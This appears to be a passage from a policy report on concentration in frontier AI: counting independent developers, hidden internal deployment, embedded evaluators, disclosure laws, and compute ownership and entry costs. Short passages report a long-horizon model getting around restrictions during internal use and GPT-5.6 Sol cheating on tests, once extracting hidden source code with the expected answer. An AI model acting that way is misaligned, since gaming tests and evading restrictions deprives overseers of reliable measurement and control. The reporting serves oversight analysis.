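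A developer may also depend on a rival's model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, or training on its outputs. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which left little time for distillation but doesn't rule it out. If the claim is right, Moonshot is less independent than its score suggests, because it would have progressed more slowly without Anthropic's model.

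Governments may reduce the number of independent developers further. Four of the six developers within six months of the best score are American and two are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months. An order from the US government could therefore stop every developer at the very front.

A fair way to handle uncertain ties between developers is to calculate the effective number twice, counting them first separately and then as one. In the earlier example, if the developers with 30% and 20% would act together, *H* is 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number is 2.4 instead of 3.3. Publishing both figures would show how much the result depends on the judgement about independence.

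The count is hardest to interpret when developers agree to slow down. Developers that promise to pause together act as one in that decision, so the count falls, yet the pause may give everyone else more time to change course. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project called in November for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The count helps show who would have to join. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped on 1 September, and the others had continued to improve by 14 points a year, Moonshot and Google would have caught up in about four and a half months. Competition law also usually prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back output, and for good reason, since such an agreement can protect profits just as well as it protects the public. A concentration index can't distinguish an agreement that protects profits from one that protects the public.

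### One developer or many

Having several independent developers makes a country less likely to be left without a usable supplier. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of becoming unusable for a given country, perhaps because of a fault or a political dispute. The country's chance of keeping a usable supplier is 70% with one developer and 97% with three independent ones. Going from three to ten adds less than 3 percentage points. Rivals also help regulators check a developer's claims. If one developer says a safety test is impractical, another may be able to show that it isn't.

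But each extra developer is also another company that may cut its testing short for fear of being overtaken, or release something dangerous. If each has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous release, the chance of at least one is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 40% with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because when any one actor can impose a result on everyone, the outcome depends on whoever is most reckless or mistaken. If the dangerous release is an open-weight model, nobody can take it back, so having more developers can reduce reversibility.

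These percentages are invented, and the 5% would probably rise as competition intensified. Still, they suggest that most of the insurance comes from the second and third developers, while the danger keeps growing with each one added. The developers' independence also matters more than their number. If there is a 10% chance of a chip shortage that disables every developer at once, the chance of having a usable supplier can't exceed 90%, however many developers there are.

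Some people go further and prefer a single project under government supervision. Inspectors would have one place to visit, the project would have no domestic rival, and one decision would be enough to stop it. The American atomic bomb programme lends this view some support, because Congress moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission with a single act in 1946. That would have been much harder if ten private companies had been building bombs. But the American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so a single national project may not prevent a race for long.

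The more serious problem is that a single project is easy to reverse for the government supervising it and very hard for everyone else. If the government itself needs correcting, its opponents have no other developer to turn to, and rebuilding one would take years of hiring and construction. Merging developers is probably much easier than separating them again, so option value favors keeping several until the supervision has been shown to work, unless the race between them is so dangerous that waiting would do more harm than merging.

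### When the leader's research speeds up

A month of progress may not represent about the same gain from one year to the next, as all these cut-offs assume. According to Globaia, the faster growth that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores amounts to about 29 points a year, up from 15. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up it estimated at the company.

Suppose a leader improves by 29 points a year while a rival 5 points behind continues at 14. After a year the gap is 5 + (29 − 14) = 20 points, and the rival would need about 17 months to close it even if the leader stopped. If the rival also speeds up to 29 points a year, the gap stays at 5 points and would take two months to close if the leader stopped. A 5-point lead, worth about four months at the old rate of 14 points a year, could therefore become trivial or decisive depending on whether the rival speeds up too.

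The evidence on this is thin. When METR included other companies' models, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the tests. In the AI Futures Project's model, if each gain sped up the next, 2027 alone would bring four to five years of progress at the old pace. A rival five calendar months behind would then be missing roughly 20 to 25 months of old-pace progress. The forecasters think China could probably steal the training recipe and follow within a few months, which would keep the gap from growing so large. They call their analysis highly preliminary, and it rests on METR's judgement of a single company.

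A lead in months is still informative, but it is an increasingly poor measure of how much more the leader can do. The gap in points, and whether it is widening, would be a better warning than the number of developers within a fixed cut-off.

### A count that can collapse between readings

The count does poorly on the timing criterion. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both improved by 29 points a year from 1 September, and everyone else by 14, the other four developers would all have dropped out of the six-month group in under seven weeks. A quarterly index might show six developers in one reading and two in the next.

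It also gives false alarms. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was more than 11 points above September's best, so any developer that had released nothing since September would have fallen outside the six-month cut-off. Some of these developers may just have been between releases, and a second reading three months later would show whether they were.

Anyone can repeat the calculation because Epoch AI publishes its scores, but existing scores can change when Epoch refits the whole index to add models and tests. The score of Meta's original Muse Spark fell from 155.1 in the figures published in May to 152.6 in September, a drop equal to about two months of progress, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of its index, so Globaia stopped using that index for long-run comparisons. Developers can also distort the results by training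 for the tests, so Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions and answers private.

It is less clear that the count tracks the right thing. It shows how many organisations can build advanced AI, but a dissatisfied user also needs to know whether it can switch. A ministry whose records and procedures fit only one supplier's system gets little help from the existence of ten developers. The useful number for that ministry is how many suppliers it could move to before its current contract ran out. Finding that number would require asking the ministry or, better, having it try to switch.

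## Capability that outsiders cannot see

If only a developer's own staff use its strongest system, public rankings may be wrong about who leads and by how much. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of scheming against their developers, examined the practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and warned that economic and strategic incentives could soon lead companies to keep more systems entirely internal. For example, a model that is very good at AI research might earn its developer more by speeding up work on the next model than by answering customers' questions.

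If a government relies on public test scores, the time between a model's internal use and its release adds to the delay before the government can respond. This added delay matters most if the government could otherwise act within weeks.

### How large the gap could be

The gap can be measured in points (the score of a developer's best internal model minus the score of its best public model) or in time (how long ago the developer first had a model as good as its current public one).

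Suppose a company improves steadily, releases a model every three months, and uses each one internally for two months first. On release day, its staff are two months of progress ahead of the public. Their lead grows to five months just before the next release. In general, with a delay of *d* and an interval of *R* between releases, the lead runs from *d* to *d* + *R* and averages *d* + *R*/2. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the lead in this example would be 2.3 to 5.8 points. At 29 points a year, it would be 4.8 to 12.1 points, which could exceed the 7 points that separated six developers in September.

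Internal capability can exceed what outsiders see even when a company releases its models without delay. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies configure internal systems differently and give them privileged access, for instance to the code that other AI systems run on. Employees may therefore be able to do things with a model that paying customers can't.

### Clues from outside

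The most useful clue would be a date of first internal use in a model's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its tests. Without that date, a research result can substitute, since the model must have existed when it produced the result. OpenAI has announced several such results this year, beginning with *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) in February. On 1 August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions that, as Willison (2026) noted, came from an internal version of Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered that model's release in early September.

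| OpenAI model | Existed inside the company by | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | May 2026 | None by 20 July | At least two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Began 3 September | At least 33 days |
| Model behind the October mathematics results | September 2026 | None by 6 October | Some weeks, and still running |

All of these delays are minimums, and all come from one company that likes to announce mathematics.

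OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post in July. OpenAI could easily reverse the deployment because no customers depended on it. Outsiders knew that the model existed, but they learned about the failures and the pause only when OpenAI chose to describe them, and the post doesn't say when either happened.

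In October, OpenAI published work by another internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, this time with more detail. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one group for every 11 problems. Including the total is an improvement, since Willison had complained in August that OpenAI didn't say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. Anyone can also check the proofs that OpenAI has translated into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. But OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports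 that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used.

Correct proofs show that a model has at least a certain level of ability in a subject the company wanted to advertise. Outsiders can learn little from them about the model's skill at hacking or AI research, which a company may prefer not to disclose.

Electricity and chips set a rough limit on training. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so no model trained there in that time could have used more. But power readings don't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations.

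Employees know far more than outsiders, but they can lose their jobs for talking. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access. Such accounts can reveal what official figures leave out, but they come too irregularly to show a trend. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

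### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

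Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. They probably didn't often mistake human-led work for Claude's, because the February figure would then have been higher. But if a newer model did the rating in August, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides up and weights the work. If Claude led 26 of 100 projects, but those projects took only a tenth of the total working time, its share would be 26% by number of projects and 10% by working time.

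Outsiders can't settle these questions without the underlying work records, and releasing those would expose Anthropic's research. An evaluator with access could test the index with fairly little effort by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing Claude's answers. In a sample of 400 pieces of work, a share of 26% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. But even a perfectly accurate index, like other measures of use, wouldn't show whether Anthropic's researchers could go back to doing the work themselves.

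In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report's claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

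### When the model cheats on the test

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a usable measurement of its capability. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

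METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years.

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured capability. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester drops the five cheating attempts. Only the 70% rate would put tasks of that length within the model's horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR's usual method puts GPT-5.6 roughly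 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

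### What the law makes companies disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the usual regulatory approach as requiring little disclosure about internal use and imposing most duties only once outsiders can use an AI system.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial exception. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the state can learn things that the public can't. Because these requirements concern catastrophic risk, a company that has handed half its research to AI does not have to report that fact if it sees no such risk. It also does not have to publish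 when its staff began using a model or how well the model scored, and both facts are needed to measure the gap.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. An audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but it will show little about internal models if those promises hardly mention them.

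Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's development and reporting to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A model that never goes on the market may be largely exempt, since the Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

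### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they might help. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can judge those by testing the model alone.

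Anthropic has kept its promise more fully. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at the company shows the arrangement's value but also its limits, because most of the best evidence is blacked out in the published version.

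Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

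OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and their contact with staff is restricted, which critics complain about in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

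One of Apollo's terms deserves copying because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding. Apollo can't publish something it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Small teams of outside researchers will miss things whatever the terms of their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them there than not.

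### How much needs to stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails would help anyone trying to defeat it, and rivals or foreign intelligence services would like to have the training methods. METR agrees that developers should be able to check reports for sensitive technical details. But a person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

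Measuring the gap requires much less information than a full safety assessment. The date on which staff began using a model, and its score on a common test, would give a thief almost no help in building it. Disclosing them does carry a risk, because rivals would learn how far behind they were, and a company that finds itself ten points behind may skimp on testing to catch up. But ignorance of rivals' progress can also drive a race. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped justify a large American build-up. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

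METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to a workable method. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company at a set time instead of waiting for a release. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. If an evaluator did this every quarter and published the gap in points, perhaps three months late to make it less useful to rivals, outsiders could track the gap over time. The companies would have to let the evaluator publish that number without their approval, whereas in METR's exercise they approved all non-public information before it was published.

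## Ownership of compute and entry by new firms

Even if we knew what the leading developers have built internally, we would not know whether a new firm could catch up with them. If a challenger could appear within a year, dissatisfied customers might have an alternative, and current suppliers have a reason to treat them well. Contestability, meaning how realistically a challenger can displace an incumbent, depends on the cost of entering a market and, less obviously, the cost of leaving it.

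### When the threat of entry is enough

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that even a market with a single supplier can have competitive prices. Suppose one airline flies a route and charges $300 for a seat that costs it $200 to provide. A rival could move an aircraft onto the route, sell seats at $250, and fly the aircraft elsewhere once the first airline cut its fares. If entering and leaving the route is easy, the first airline can't keep charging $300. If it costs a rival nothing, the first airline can charge no more than its average cost, even if no rival has ever flown the route.

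The limiting case has three demanding conditions:

- Newcomers can use the same technology as incumbents and buy inputs at the same prices, and customers think their products are as good.
- Newcomers can leave without loss, because they can resell or reuse whatever they bought.
- Newcomers can win customers and make money before the incumbents change their prices.

Sunk costs, which a firm can't recover by leaving, break the second condition. If a newcomer spends *K* to enter, could recover *R* by selling up, and has *T* years before the incumbents respond, entry is profitable only if its yearly profit before they respond exceeds (*K* − *R*)/*T*. Suppose *K* is $5 billion and the incumbents take six months to respond. A newcomer that could recover $4 billion needs profits of more than $2 billion a year, and one that could recover only $1 billion needs more than $8 billion. Incumbents can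 earn up to that threshold from the customers a newcomer could win without attracting entry. If they respond within a month, even the newcomer that could recover $4 billion needs more than $12 billion a year.

Airlines, the theory's standard example, fit it only in part. After the United States deregulated fares in 1978, economists found that fares on a route depended on how many airlines flew it, which wouldn't matter if the threat of entry were enough to keep fares down. But Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson showed in 2008 that established airlines cut fares on a route once Southwest was operating at both ends, before it sold any tickets between them. So the threat of entry has some effect, at least when the challenger is well known and already nearby.

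Frontier AI is further from the ideal than airlines are. A developer can resell its chips but not the computing time it used to train a model, and the model may be worth little if a rival has a better one. Incumbents can also change their prices in an afternoon. Newcomers may not have the same technology, because AI speeds up the development of new AI models, as Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr pointed out in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). If only a rival's staff can use the best tool for building the next model, newcomers can't buy it.

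### Owning chips, renting them and switching them off

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips against Nvidia's H100 by peak speed.

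The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies the main suppliers:

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
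| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

Almost half of the compute in the table serves OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of it. The table's total, about 6.1 million, is only some 30% of the world's AI compute. The rest runs tasks such as choosing advertisements, or serves other cloud customers.

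Renting should make entry easier, because a newcomer that rents chips doesn't have to sell them if it fails. So if hyperscalers are buying chips to rent to newcomers, their share of ownership could rise while the market becomes more open. But this depends on the contracts. A developer that can cancel next month has committed little money, while one that has promised to pay for five years has committed nearly as much as if it had bought the chips. Some companies that rent out chips also compete with their customers. Google supplies Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

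Ownership is also different from the power to switch the chips off. A cloud company can cut off a tenant within the limits of their contract. A court or the government of the country where the data centre stands can also cut the tenant off. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Even as a paying customer and part of a state, the ministry couldn't keep those services running on Microsoft's machines.

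Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't show who could stop a chip from working. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, attributes some jointly owned data centres to a single technology company, and doesn't track which country the chips are in. An American company's chip counts as American-owned even if it is in a Gulf data centre, financed by outside investors and rented to a French developer. At least four parties might be able to stop it working. The few companies that rent out chips could help a regulator halt a dangerous training run, but they could also cut off a developer they have fallen out with.

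### What it costs to reach the frontier

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Yet the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million at rental prices. Both figures leave out the large expense of earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI has found that experiments used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

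A year of research computing is therefore a better measure of entry cost than a single training run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 figure at around $17 billion. Epoch AI reports that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Matching that share would have cost another company about $8 billion, excluding staff. It would cost about $25 billion in 2026 if the split has stayed the same.

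A challenger probably needs less than these sums, because it can copy published methods and skip the leader's failed experiments. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, a quarter of OpenAI's research computing bill for that year. In September 2026 it was less than a year behind the frontier on Epoch's capabilities index, which suggests that getting close to the frontier costs far less than leading it.

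Incumbents' spending may also deter challengers. A company that has already paid for its data centres will keep selling at any price that covers electricity and staff, because closing them wouldn't recover the money. Newcomers can therefore expect a price war if they enter. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Barr, speaking in Milan on 16 November 2026, expected the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. Their other obligations, including long-term contracts and leases, could exceed $3 trillion. That figure is a maximum, and firms generally state such obligations without discounting later payments. Barr added that the hyperscalers' investment and borrowing since 2020 might soon surpass those of the telecoms boom that began in 1995.

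### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

A new firm with enough money still has to get chips. Epoch AI says that Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and that the top hyperscalers provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025. New firms are therefore competing for chips with Nvidia's largest customers, who can place larger orders further in advance.

Those customers are also Nvidia's most serious competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designed itself, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Anthropic was planning to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026, so a developer can now partly avoid Nvidia.

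An AI developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes both. To print the finest features, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A shift from Nvidia to Google would make chip design look more competitive without making the supply of AI chips any safer from a war over Taiwan or a fire at ASML. China's experience suggests that ASML is hard to replace. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one of these machines to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it didn't renew the licence the next year, and ASML never shipped the machine. China has spent heavily on alternatives for years, but its chipmakers have had to use older equipment.

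A useful measure would record the number of suppliers at each layer of the supply chain and how long it would take to replace the largest. A developer could perhaps move its models from Nvidia chips to TPUs in months. A new factory for advanced chips takes several years to build, and no company other than ASML has shown that it could sell a working alternative to ASML's machines.

### Signs that newcomers can still get in

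The price of using AI of a given capability has fallen very fast. Stanford HAI's 2025 index reported that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, about 280 times less.

New developers have also kept appearing. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first open-weight language model in April 2025 and said the small model beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, released its Large 3 model with open weights in December 2025. In September 2026, ten developers were within a year of the best score on Epoch's index. Xiaomi and Mistral were not among them, but xAI and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, were within six months.

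Barr made a similar observation at Yale on 12 November, in a speech that otherwise warned about concentration. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* quotes him as saying that "vigorous competition among the AI firms so far" had kept access fairly broad. He also thought small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. He is probably right about that, which is why how open the market is depends so much on which part of it one looks at.

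### Signs that the way in is narrowing

In the same speech, Barr said that the AI leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", as Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* reports. In July he had explained why, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. AI has economies of scale, since more data and computing power produce better models, and economies of scope, since a developer can use the same resources for many products. He called the dominance of a few firms a scenario, not a prediction.

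Supply deals could make that advantage last longer. In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue, some control and exclusivity rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to get computing power. But terms can also loosen, as when Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider that month. OpenAI has since signed up others.

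In Milan, Barr described the same flow of money as "circular financing". Hyperscalers and chip makers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent chips from their investors. According to Asianet Newsable, he said the sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients. The money does pay for new firms to enter the market, and Anthropic could hardly have grown as it did without investment from Amazon and Google. But a newcomer that depends on an incumbent's money is a weak check on that incumbent, which can decline to invest again. The number of well-funded challengers might also fall quickly if a few large companies changed their plans.

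In July 2025, after a 21-month investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well, with Amazon and Microsoft each taking 30 to 40% of customers' spending on infrastructure. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had abused its position by shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, which would deny newcomers a way to reach customers. Competition law is better at stopping takeovers than at dealing with lesser forms of dependence. In March 2025, for example, the British authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not enough control.

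Larger firms have absorbed some challengers anyway. SpaceX acquired xAI, the only major independent developer that owned most of its chips. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed competing chips, and hired its founder. The fall in valuations that Barr worries about could speed up this consolidation. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

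Busts can also help newcomers. When the telecoms boom ended, creditors sold fibre-optic networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and later internet companies benefited from the cheap capacity. AI chips are less suited to such reuse, since fibre lasts for decades and a five-year-old chip uses a lot of electricity for the computing it does. The outcome would depend on who could still afford to buy when prices were low, and Barr says firms with weaker credit already face much higher costs of capital.

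### Falling prices with no new leader

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led Epoch's index since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and all three existed before then. AI prices fall every year, which suggests strong competition, but it is unclear whether new firms can enter the market and compete with these three.

Prices can fall even when AI developers face little competition, because costs are falling too. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a quantity of AI output that costs it $8 to supply. A year later, better chips and methods have cut the cost to $1, and it charges $4. Its customers pay 60% less, but its margin has risen from 20% to 75%. Even a monopolist would usually cut prices if its costs fell that fast, because it would gain from selling more.

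The absence of a new leader doesn't show that entry is blocked or that competition is weak. In a perfectly contestable market, new firms would have little reason to enter, since incumbents would already be charging no more than their costs. Three incumbents can also compete hard with one another even if no new firm enters.

New firms compete mostly in AI that is about a year behind the frontier. Many companies can supply these older systems, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so prices stay near cost. At the frontier, a customer who needs the best system has only two or three suppliers to choose from, and a newcomer needs billions of dollars that it may never recover. Competition from new firms therefore holds down the price of older AI, which benefits most users, but it has little influence over what the leading firms do next.

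This benefit also depends on the leaders continuing to release their models. Some followers train on a leader's outputs, as the White House science adviser alleged Moonshot did, and they can't do that with a model only the leader can use. If the leaders kept their strongest systems for internal use, the price of older AI could keep falling for a while even as the gap to the frontier grew.

### Which measure to watch

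Four measures are plausible candidates, and none of them does well on all five criteria:

| Measure | Tracks lost options | Regular | Early | False alarms | Hard to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of entrants | Fairly directly | Few cases to count | No | Many, as one failure can be bad luck | A hiring deal can disguise an exit |
| Profit margins | Loosely | Quarterly for listed firms | No | Many | Accounting choices matter |
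| Cost of entry | Fairly directly | No standard estimate | Yes | Some | Announced spending may never happen |
| Top firms' share of compute | Partly | Quarterly estimates | Sometimes | Many, if owners rent chips out | Relies on company disclosures |

The share of compute is the easiest indicator to obtain, but small changes in it mean little. Epoch AI gives two figures for the five hyperscalers' share at the start of 2024, 63% and about 60%, and the difference equals more than half a year of the trend. The figures are also late for some purposes and early for others, because they count chips when the maker records the sale, which according to Epoch AI can be weeks or months before the chips are installed.

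Profit margins are hard to interpret because developers that invest heavily may lose money even if they have a lot of market power. Margins also depend on how long a company assumes its chips will last. Spreading the cost of $12 billion of chips over six years instead of three cuts the yearly expense from $4 billion to $2 billion, which raises reported profit without any change in the market. The share of national income that goes to workers is an even broader indicator. Barr said at Yale that it had fallen to a record low of 52.8% in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, but the decline began in 2001, and he gave several causes besides concentration.

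Entry cost is probably the best of the four indicators, provided that it counts only the money a failed entrant would lose. Each quarter, analysts could estimate how much a new company would have to spend to come within six months of the best public model, and how much of that it could recover if it gave up. The unrecoverable amount would fall if chips became easy to rent by the month and rise if developers had to sign five-year contracts, even if the hyperscalers' share of ownership stayed the same. Analysts would also need to estimate how much compute a newcomer could rent from a company that doesn't compete with it, because the price is irrelevant if nobody will sell. They would disagree about both estimates by billions of dollars. But the gap between the $8 billion and $25 billion calculated for OpenAI's research computing is large enough that it would remain despite considerable disagreement.

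Even an early signal may not leave enough time for an ordinary competition inquiry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. The British investigation into cloud services lasted long enough for compute to grow about elevenfold at that rate, and it ended by recommending a further investigation.

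## Veto points and limits on executive power

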